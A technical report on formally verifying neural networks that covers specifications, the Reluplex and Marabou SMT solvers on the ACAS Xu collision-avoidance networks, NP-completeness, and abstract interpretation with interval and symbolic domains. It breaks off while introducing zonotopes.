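# Symbolic verification of AI systems and its relation to abstract interpretation of neural networks

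## What it means to verify a learned model

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to circuits, compilers and aircraft software, which people design by hand. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from training on examples, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an early verification method that Pulina and Tacchella published in 2010 worked on networks of fewer than ten neurons. By 2025, the best tools could prove some properties of networks with more than a million neurons, as Manino, Farias and colleagues noted in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

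Most methods for checking whether a network meets a requirement belong to one of two families. Symbolic verification writes the network and the requirement as a logical formula, and a solver or proof checker then decides whether any input breaks the requirement. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for analysing ordinary programs, computes a simple set, such as a box, that is certain to contain every output the network can produce. If every output in that set meets the requirement, the network does too. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides the field similarly, into constraint-based and abstraction-based techniques. The strongest current tools combine techniques from both families.

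### The network and the specification

Once training has set a network's weights, the network is a fixed mathematical function from input vectors to output vectors. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this function as a chain of layers, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁. Each layer takes the vector z from the layer before it and computes σ(Wz + b), where the matrix W and the vector b hold the trained numbers and σ is a simple nonlinear activation function. Much of the verification literature deals with the ReLU activation function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A tiny network in Albarghouthi's book computes 2x + 1 and then applies a ReLU, so an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −2 gives 0. Such a network has no loops. Even a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, can be unrolled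 into a loop-free network for a sentence of any given length.

It is less obvious what anyone should prove about such a function. When Alan Turing proved a program correct in 1949, the program computed factorials, and he could compare it with the mathematical definition of a factorial. Recognising a cat has no such definition, nor does translating English into Hindi, and Albarghouthi concludes that proving full correctness is unrealistic for tasks of this kind. Researchers prove narrower properties instead, usually of this form:

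for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

A specification consists of a precondition P, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q, which the resulting outputs must meet. A specification may be false, as in Albarghouthi's example of the function x + 1 with the precondition that x is at most 0.1 and the postcondition that the output is at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, and this single counterexample refutes the specification.

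Researchers have studied robustness more than any other specification. For a particular image of a handwritten 7 that the network classifies correctly, P admits every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most a small amount, say a tenth of the range from white to black. Q requires the network to classify all of these images as 7. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues pointed out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that this condition covers images that are in no data set, so a network cannot learn it from data alone.

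Robustness is also something of a compromise. A user would presumably like a guarantee for every legible handwritten 7, but nobody has a formula for that set. Researchers usually specify a small region around each of a collection of known images instead, so a proof covers those regions but not the 7s that fall between them. Albarghouthi is one of several researchers who argue that specification is harder than verification.

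### From testing to a search for counterexamples

Some functions are small enough to test exhaustively. A computer can run through all of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, and Manino and colleagues used brute force to establish the correct verdicts for benchmarks built from single mathematical functions. Images have too many possible values to test this way. Each image in MNIST, the standard data set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If every pixel could take just three values, its own and one step to either side, the region around a single image would hold 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or roughly 10³⁷⁴. Most verifiers work over the real numbers, where the region contains infinitely many images.

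Testing can still refute a specification with a single bad input, but it cannot confirm that the specification holds. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) makes this criticism of the many techniques that search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network go wrong. A failed search does not guarantee that no such inputs exist, even within a very small range.

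A verifier gets further by working on the negation. The specification is false exactly when some input meets the precondition and its output misses the postcondition:

P(x) and not Q(f(x)).

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. If this formula is satisfiable, the x that satisfies it is a counterexample to the specification. If it is unsatisfiable, the region contains no counterexample, which proves that the specification holds there. This turns a claim about infinitely many inputs into a single search, and computer scientists already had programs for such searches. The most important here are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a formula over numbers, bits or other data has a solution.

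For the handwritten 7, "not Q" means that at least one of the other nine digits scores at least as high as 7. A solver has to rule out all nine cases to prove robustness, but only has to find one that holds to disprove it.

The standard language for these queries, VNN-LIB, also uses the negated form. In version 2.0, which Roy, Antony and colleagues presented in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a query declares the network's inputs and outputs and then lists constraints on them, without "for every" or "there exists". The network is stored in a separate file, so a verifier can read the same file that engineers deploy. Users must negate the property themselves, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the language's weaknesses. It is easy to write Q instead of "not Q" by mistake. Any input on which the network behaves well will then produce the result "satisfiable", and the user may mistake a good network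 for a broken one.

### Proved, broken, unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means no counterexample exists. "Broken" means the verifier found one. "Unknown" means it ran out of time or its method was too coarse to reach a conclusion.

The scoring rules of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, give some idea of how much tool builders value each of these answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. If one tool returns "proved" and another "broken", they run the second tool's counterexample through the network, and if it has not supplied a valid one, its answer counts as wrong. Anybody can therefore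 check a "broken" answer by running the network once, but a "proved" answer has to be taken on trust unless the verifier also writes out a proof that a separate program can check.

How much trust a verifier deserves depends on two properties. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true specification in the class it handles. (Some papers define these terms differently. Liu and colleagues, for instance, also require a complete solver never to return "unknown".) Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "proved" would be complete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a more realistic example of a complete but unsound verifier, a program that searches for adversarial examples and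 returns "proved" whenever it finds none. It passes every robust network, but it also passes any fragile network whose adversarial examples the search misses.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement for all formal methods. By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether the program is correct, so a sound tool must give up full automation, generality or completeness. This trade-off is comparatively easy to make for networks without loops. A verifier that handles only ReLU networks and linear constraints gives up a great deal of generality, but it can be automatic, sound and complete. It can also take a long time to run. Manino and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties, and that the worst case gets worse as the number of activations grows.

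Abstract interpretation is normally incomplete. The set it computes contains every real output but may also contain other points. If the entire set satisfies Q, the real outputs do too, and Q is proved. If part of the set violates Q, that part may contain a real output or only points added by the approximation, and the computation cannot show which. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, describes this as a "don't know" state. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, an incomplete solver may return "violated" here even though the specification is true. It is safer to follow the competition's rule and answer "unknown" in this case unless an actual counterexample has been found.

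A verifier's soundness guarantee applies only to the network as the verifier models it. Most verifiers model it with real-number arithmetic, but a computer that rounds after every operation computes a slightly different function.

### Four uses of the word "symbolic"

Researchers use the word "symbolic" for at least four different activities, so a reader moving between papers can easily confuse them.

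The most direct approach is to encode the network as a formula. Every neuron gets a variable, every weighted sum becomes an equation, and every ReLU becomes a choice between two linear cases. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) defines the task as finding values for the nodes that fit both the network and the constraints, or concluding that none exist.

Other researchers start from source code. Manino and colleagues take a network written in C, add an assertion that states the property, and give the file to a general-purpose software verifier. Such a tool has to model the machine's number formats and memory, which a verifier for idealised networks doesn't need to model. A related technique, symbolic execution, runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs and collects the conditions under which each path through the code occurs. *Symbolic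 Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies it by translating a ReLU network into an ordinary program, in which each ReLU becomes an if-else branch.

In a third group of papers, "symbolic" describes the program, not the proof method. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) study what they call neuro-symbolic programs, in which conventional code calls a trained network. One of their examples is a car whose network-based controller must keep it on the road in a shifting crosswind. To prove that the car stays on the road, they use a fact about the network as one lemma, and the rest of the argument is about the road, the wind and the code around the controller.

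Wang and colleagues also use the term "symbolic intervals" for the method in their tool ReluVal, which they present as a way to do without SMT solvers. ReluVal computes bounds on each neuron's output and, where possible, keeps them as expressions in the inputs instead of plain numbers. In their example, a network computes 2x − x for x between 0 and 1. With plain numbers, 2x lies between 0 and 2 and x between 0 and 1, so the computed range for the difference is −1 to 2. With expressions, 2x − x simplifies to x, which gives the exact range, 0 to 1. Szász and colleagues likewise call affine arithmetic, a similar technique for carrying expressions through a calculation, a symbolic approach.

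This report counts three methods as symbolic verification: encoding a network as a formula, checking its source code with a software verifier, and proving a program that calls a network correct. Each states the property in logic and uses a solver or proof checker to check it. Symbolic intervals count as abstract interpretation, because their expressions are used to compute a tighter set around the possible outputs, which is then compared with the specification to reach a verdict. The two categories overlap, since some software verifiers use abstract interpretation internally.

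The term "neural verification" is less ambiguous. It means verifying neural networks by any method. Liu and colleagues' software library NeuralVerification.jl, for example, contains both solver-based and set-based methods.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

Real networks are too large to work through on paper, so it helps to have one that is not. Let

d(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

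This network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the input also connects directly to the output, which is x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At x = 0.6 the output is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = 0, and at x = −0.6 it is −0.6 − 0 + 0.6 = 0. The output is 0 for every number x, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x.

The property to prove is that d is below 0.1. As a specification, P(x) is the condition that x lies between −1 and 1, and Q is the condition that the output is less than 0.1. The property is plainly true, with room to spare. A verifier, however, starts with only the weights and the two conditions, and it must establish that no number x satisfies both

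−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≥ 0.1.

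## A collision-avoidance network checked by an SMT solver

In 2017, general-purpose solvers could rarely answer queries like this one for networks with hundreds of neurons, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University built an SMT solver specifically for ReLU networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), they used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, about ten times the size of the largest networks that earlier methods had verified. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions.

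### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer system intended to prevent more collisions with fewer unnecessary alerts, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. Its developers worked out in advance what to advise in a huge number of situations and stored the results in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with neural networks. The resulting 45 networks take up less than 3 MB in total.

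The system uses seven pieces of information: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers picked nine values for the time and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations of time and previous advisory. Each network takes the other five measurements as inputs and scores five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can stay on course, and the other four are weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) points out that the developers chose many small networks over one large one because of hardware constraints, but that this also made verification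 easier.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network's inputs vary continuously, so it could still give bad advice in cases between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to rule out particular kinds of bad advice. Property 3, for instance, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both aircraft moving at more than 950 feet per second. At those speeds the gap closes in under a second. The property requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score.

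A proof of property 3 covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, but it concerns only a single piece of advice. It does not show that an aircraft following the networks' advice over time will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

### Three ways to encode a ReLU

To check property 3, a solver searches for a counterexample. The query consists of the input ranges, the network's equations, and four inequalities that make the "clear of conflict" score no higher than each of the other scores. All of these constraints are linear except the ReLUs. The simplex method is a standard algorithm that can usually find a solution to linear constraints quickly or show that none exists.

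The simplest way to include a ReLU with input x and output y is an if-then-else expression, which ordinary SMT solvers accept:

y = (if x ≥ 0 then x else 0).

Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, needs a different encoding. It accepts variables that can only be 0 or 1, so the query can include a variable a that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. With a very large constant M, the constraints are

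y ≥ 0, −M(1 − a) ≤ x − y ≤ M(1 − a), y ≤ Ma, x ≤ Ma.

If a = 1, the second constraint forces y = x, and the last two have no effect because M is so large. If a = 0, the second constraint has no effect, and the others force y = 0 and x ≤ 0.

Both encodings leave the solver with two cases per ReLU. A network with n ReLUs can therefore produce up to 2ⁿ linear problems, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Each problem is easy to solve, but no computer could solve them all.

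Reluplex instead adds the ReLU to the solver as a primitive constraint. Each ReLU has an input variable b, connected to the previous layer, and an output variable f, connected to the next layer. The solver treats f = max(0, b) as a single constraint and splits it into cases only when necessary.

### How Reluplex searches

The name Reluplex combines "ReLU" and "simplex". The simplex method keeps a list of equations and a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their allowed limits. Each equation expresses one variable in terms of others, as in y = u − v. The solver can change u or v directly and recalculate y, which is called an update. To change y directly, it first rearranges the equation to u = y + v, which is called a pivot. If y is outside its limits and no change to u or v within their own limits would bring it closer, the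 problem has no solution.

Reluplex uses the same operations, but it also lets a ReLU's two variables disagree for a while:

1. Set every variable to 0.
2. If a variable is outside its limits, use pivots and updates to bring it back.
3. Once every variable is within its limits, look for a ReLU with the wrong output, such as b = 0 and f = 0.5. Change b or f to make them agree, then go back to step 2, since the change may have pushed another variable outside its limits.
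4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem in two, with b ≥ 0 in one branch and b ≤ 0 in the other, and search each branch separately.

If the solver reaches values that satisfy every limit and every ReLU, those values are a counterexample to the property. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property is proved. The threshold of five came from experiments, but any fixed threshold guarantees that the search ends, as long as the simplex steps follow a rule that prevents endless loops.

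Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query is whether an input from 0 to 1 can produce an output from 0.5 to 1. (They describe the output as always identical to the input. It is actually |x|, which is the same for inputs in this range.) Reluplex raises the output to 0.5, repairs one ReLU and, after three pivots, finds a solution at input 0.5 without splitting.

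Splitting takes a lot of computation, and two further techniques reduce the number of splits. One is bound tightening, which uses the equations to narrow the limits on each variable. If b has a lower limit above 0, the ReLU is active in every possible solution, and the solver can replace it with f = b. If b has an upper limit below 0, the ReLU is inactive and f = 0. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for bound tightening to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

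Conflict analysis helps when the solver reaches a contradiction. Suppose it has made eight nested splits, and the contradiction follows from the fifth. The last three splits did not contribute, so the solver can undo them without trying their other branches.

### The example network, solved exactly

The example network d(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) needs six variables: the input x, the output d, and an input and output for each ReLU. The query "d is at least 0.1" becomes

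b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, d = x − f₁ + f₂,

f₁ = max(0, b₁), f₂ = max(0, b₂),

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, d ≥ 0.1.

Without bound tightening, a run of Reluplex could go as follows. Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies everything except d ≥ 0.1. The solver raises d to 0.1 and keeps the equation for d true by raising f₂ to 0.1. The second ReLU is now wrong, since its input is 0 and its output is 0.1, so the solver raises b₂ to 0.1. But b₂ = −x, so x becomes −0.1, and the equation for d now requires f₂ = 0.2. The ReLU is wrong again by the same amount. The next repair leads to b₂ = 0.2 and f₂ = 0.3. After five repairs, x is −0.5, b₂ is 0.5 and f₂ is 0.6. The solver is no closer to a solution, so it splits.

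Both ReLUs switch at x = 0, so splitting on either one divides the problem by the sign of x.

- If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is active and f₁ = x. The second has the input −x, which is at most 0, so f₂ = 0. Then d = x − x + 0 = 0.
- If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU is inactive and f₁ = 0. The second has the input −x, which is at least 0, so f₂ = −x. Then d = x − 0 − x = 0.

Neither branch allows d ≥ 0.1, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property is proved. The two ReLUs have four combinations of active and inactive states, but the solver only had to check two because the sign of x determines the state of both.

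Bound tightening could have proved this property without a split, though more slowly. Since f₂ is at most 1 and d is at least 0.1, the equation for d implies that x is at least −0.9. Then f₂ is at most 0.9, so x is at least −0.8. Each round raises the lower limit on x by 0.1, and after about twenty rounds the limit exceeds 1, leaving no possible value for x.

### The 2017 experiments

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks. They used eight simple queries to check whether a certain output could reach a certain value, and allowed four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, seven in under ten seconds and the other in 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Gurobi took about a second whenever it could avoid splitting into cases, and otherwise ran out of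 time.

All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find solutions, not how well they prove that none exist. The encoding may also have slowed Gurobi. During its search, Gurobi can treat the variable a as a fraction between 0 and 1, and with a very large M, almost any values of x and y then satisfy the constraints. The large gap between Reluplex and the general SMT solvers has lasted, however. In preliminary experiments reported in *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), CVC4's successor CVC5 did not solve any ACAS Xu queries within two hours.

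The main experiment covered the ten properties. Some apply to most or all of the 45 networks and others to just one, which makes 171 queries in total. The times below are sums over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 | 1,522,384 |
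| 2 | In the same situations, "clear of conflict" does not get the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 broken | 23 | 372,903 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
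| 6 | If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken | 11 | 116,697 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left", even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 | 227,002 |
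| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (on a different network from property 6) | 1 | Proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 queries, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in 5. The answers took about ten days of computing time altogether.

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues decided that the behaviour was acceptable, in effect dropping the requirement rather than changing the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Property 2 applies only to networks for which the previous advice was a turn, and these may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score. The solver could establish that such inputs exist, but people who understood the system had to decide whether they mattered.

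For property 8, however, the solver found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network to remove it.

They also tested robustness around five input points on one network, with five maximum distances from 0.01 to 0.1. Proofs became much slower as the distance grew. For one input point, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, by placing two copies of a network side by side and giving them slightly different inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer restricts the inputs to a small region. It worked only for small networks.

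### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also argued that no solver is likely to be fast on every network, on the grounds that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently, so that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others.

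The evidence for a "yes" answer can be the input itself, which a computer checks by running the network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) gives a different argument, in which the evidence is a list of which ReLUs are active. The list takes one bit per ReLU, and given the list, a computer can solve the remaining linear problem in polynomial time.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The negation of p is then 1 − p, and a clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

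1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The result for each clause is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the output constraint requires the sum to be n. An input that meets this constraint solves the 3-SAT problem.

The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can take any value in a range. The published formula for enforcing this does not work because it also allows values in between, such as 0.5. The proof is easy to repair by requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½. For x between 0 and 1, the left side is the distance from x to ½, so only 0 and 1 satisfy the equation.

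The translation has since found a practical use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that turns 100 random 3-SAT problems into networks. The organisers know in advance which half of the problems have solutions, so they can use the benchmark to catch faulty verifiers.

All the difficulty comes from the activation functions. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if every neuron outputs only its weighted sum, the problem reduces to linear programming. The same notes show that ReLUs can reproduce such neurons through the identity used in the example network, z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

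NP-completeness describes the worst case as networks grow. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. It does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify, or that trained networks resemble the ones built from 3-SAT problems. For property 1, Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per proved network on average, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. The deepest nesting of splits for any property was 69, on a network with 300 ReLUs. However, five queries timed out, and nobody could have predicted which ones from the size of the networks.

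Proofs can also be very long, because a proof may have to account for every branch of the search, and some searches have hundreds of thousands of branches. A counterexample is short evidence that a property is false, but nobody knows a way to give short evidence for every true property.

### The same benchmark since 2017

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a reimplementation of the same procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a different default search, called DeepSoI. It adds up the errors of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total, whereas Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time. If the total reaches zero, the solver has found a counterexample. If the search stalls, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the greatest effect on the total.

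Marabou also relies on abstract interpretation. At each new branch of the search, it runs a method called DeepPoly, which computes bounds for every neuron layer by layer, and passes the tighter bounds to the solver. One of the engineering changes was to handle a split by changing the bounds on existing variables instead of adding equations, which alone cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half.

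Marabou can also hand a whole problem to Gurobi, because the two do well on different problems. It supports more than ten types of nonlinear constraint, and researchers have applied it beyond aircraft. One group checked Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers, to see whether users could get their jobs run earlier by misreporting the resources they needed. Marabou proved that misreporting would not help for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, but it found exceptions.

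ACAS Xu remains a standard test for this family of solvers. Isac and colleagues ran several tools on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a 90-minute limit per query. Marabou solved 127. PICID, which adds clause learning to Marabou, solved 137, or 155 with 16 processor cores. NeuralSAT, which combines an SMT-style search with faster approximate methods, solved all 180.

Recent work aims to choose better splits. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the solver try splits on several candidate ReLUs before it commits to one. In Marabou, the method counts how many other ReLUs each trial split would settle and favours splits that settle ReLUs in both branches. A split that settles five ReLUs in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8. On the benchmark where it helped most, the method solved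 57% more queries.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) uses similar trials to learn facts about the network. The solver assumes that a ReLU is active and tightens the bounds. If this leads to a contradiction, the ReLU must be inactive everywhere. If it forces a second ReLU to be inactive, the solver records that implication as a lemma and uses it for the rest of the search. In the example network, it would learn that when ReLU(x) is active, ReLU(−x) is inactive. With a 20-minute limit and four processor cores, the lemmas cut the number of ACAS Xu timeouts in Marabou from 40 to 15 out of 163. All 25 additional answers were proofs, and the number of counterexamples stayed at 24.

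The benchmark has become much easier, as its time limits show. The 2025 competition used the original ten properties but applied the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, while the 2025 organisers allowed 116 seconds per query. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, is now a worked example for users of MATLAB, a commercial product. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to check it with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines approximate bounds with case splits. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since many of today's tools run on graphics processors.

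The networks also have only five inputs, so it is practical to divide the input ranges into smaller and smaller boxes and check each one separately. The MathWorks example does this, and Marabou's parallel mode divides the inputs by default only when there are ten or fewer. Networks that read images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and solvers of this kind have scaled poorly to them. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the robustness of a convolutional network that reads single MNIST digits.

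*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by applying Reluplex only to the final, fully connected layers of an image network. It then works backwards from any counterexample to an image that could have produced it. But the proofs cover small changes to the features that the earlier layers extract, not small changes to the image itself.

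## Image classifiers checked by abstract interpretation

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) presented the first sound verifier that could handle convolutional networks, which are popular for images and apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. The verifier encloses all the allowed images in a single geometric shape, computes how each layer of the network changes the shape, and checks whether every point of the final shape gives the right answer. Reluplex instead searches for a bad input.

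### Robustness as the standard task

Researchers usually test verifiers for image classifiers on robustness. The most common version limits the largest change to any single pixel, called the L∞ distance, as in the example of the handwritten 7. The allowed images form a box, with one interval per pixel. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation*, say this distance is popular because verifiers can represent a box exactly and a limit on the change to each pixel is easy to interpret. Other distances are harder to handle. For example, if the limit applies to the sum of all the changes, the box around the allowed region has n! times the region's volume, where n is the number of pixels. A verifier that can only represent boxes may therefore fail to prove robustness even if the network classifies every allowed image correctly.

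Brightening also produces a box. Gehr and colleagues took an image of an 8 and let every pixel above 0.915, on a scale from 0 to 1, become brighter. Only 84 pixels were above that threshold, but with 64-bit numbers their possible values give more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. AI2 proved in a single pass that a convolutional network classifies all of them as 8.

### Boxes

An abstract interpretation needs an abstract domain, which is the family of shapes it can use, and an abstract transformer for each type of layer. The transformer f♯ takes a shape that contains a layer's possible inputs and returns a shape that contains its possible outputs. It is sound if, for every shape S,

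{f(x) : x in S} ⊆ f♯(S).

If every layer has a sound transformer, the final shape contains every output the network can produce. Designers can therefore work on one layer type at a time.

Aircraft manufacturers already rely on abstract interpretation. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, an analyser that checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms. However, according to *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025), the classical domains for programs are not well suited to neural networks. Networks typically have no loops, but they have a huge number of nonlinear steps, each of which can add some error.

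The simplest domain gives each neuron an interval. Its rules are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],

w × [a, b] = [wa, wb] if w ≥ 0, and [wb, wa] if w < 0,

ReLU([l, u]) = [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

If the input to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, its output lies between 0 and u. The analysis takes little more computation than running the network, since it computes two bounds for each neuron instead of one value.

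Tsao (2024), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, works through a network with two inputs, x₁ from 1 to 2 and x₂ from 2 to 3, and the output

−ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂) + 0.4 × ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂).

The property to prove is that the network's output is at least 0.5. The first ReLU receives a value between −1.3 and 0.2 and outputs between 0 and 0.2. The second receives and outputs a value between 1.6 and 2.7. These ranges place the network's output between 0.44 and 1.08, which does not prove the property, even though it holds because the real minimum is 0.64. The bound of 0.44 comes from combining an output of 0.2 from the first ReLU with an output of 1.6 from the second, but no single input produces both, because the first requires x₁ = 2 and the second requires x₁ = 1.

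The same thing happens with the example network d(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, both ReLUs output between 0 and 1, so d lies between −1 − 1 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove that d is below 0.1.

### Symbolic propagation

ReluVal's method of keeping a formula for each neuron avoids some of this error. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, extended it to work with any abstract domain. Their treatment of a ReLU depends on its input range:

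- If the input cannot be negative, the output keeps the input's formula.
- If the input cannot be positive, the output is 0.
- If the range crosses zero, the output becomes a new symbol s, with a range from 0 to the upper bound.

One example network takes two inputs, x between 4 and 6 and y between 3 and 4. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x + 3y) and ReLU(x − y), and the output is the first minus the second. Since 2x + 3y lies between 17 and 24 and x − y lies between 0 and 3, both ReLUs are active and return their inputs unchanged. Subtracting these intervals bounds the output between 14 and 24. If the verifier keeps the formulas instead, the output is (2x + 3y) − (x − y) = x + 4y, which lies between 16 and 22. These bounds are tighter because terms in x and y cancel before the verifier substitutes the input ranges.

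If y instead ranges from 4.5 to 5, then x − y lies between −1 and 1.5. The second ReLU becomes a symbol s between 0 and 1.5, and the output 2x + 3y − s lies between 20 and 27. The formula no longer records that s depends on x and y.

Symbolic propagation therefore works best when few ReLUs have input ranges that cross zero. It also reduces the number that do, because tighter bounds in one layer give tighter input ranges in the next. Yang and colleagues tested a network with 1,800 ReLUs by allowing every pixel above 0.9 in one image to become brighter. Boxes alone showed that 469 of the ReLUs could not cross zero, and boxes with symbolic propagation showed this for 1,773. When every pixel above 0.4 could become brighter, the numbers fell to 177 and 263.

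In the example network, both ReLU inputs range from −1 to 1. The output becomes x − s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are each between 0 and 1, and the upper bound is again 2.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope retains part of the relationship between neurons even when a ReLU's range crosses zero. It describes every neuron by an expression

c + a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + … + aₘεₘ,

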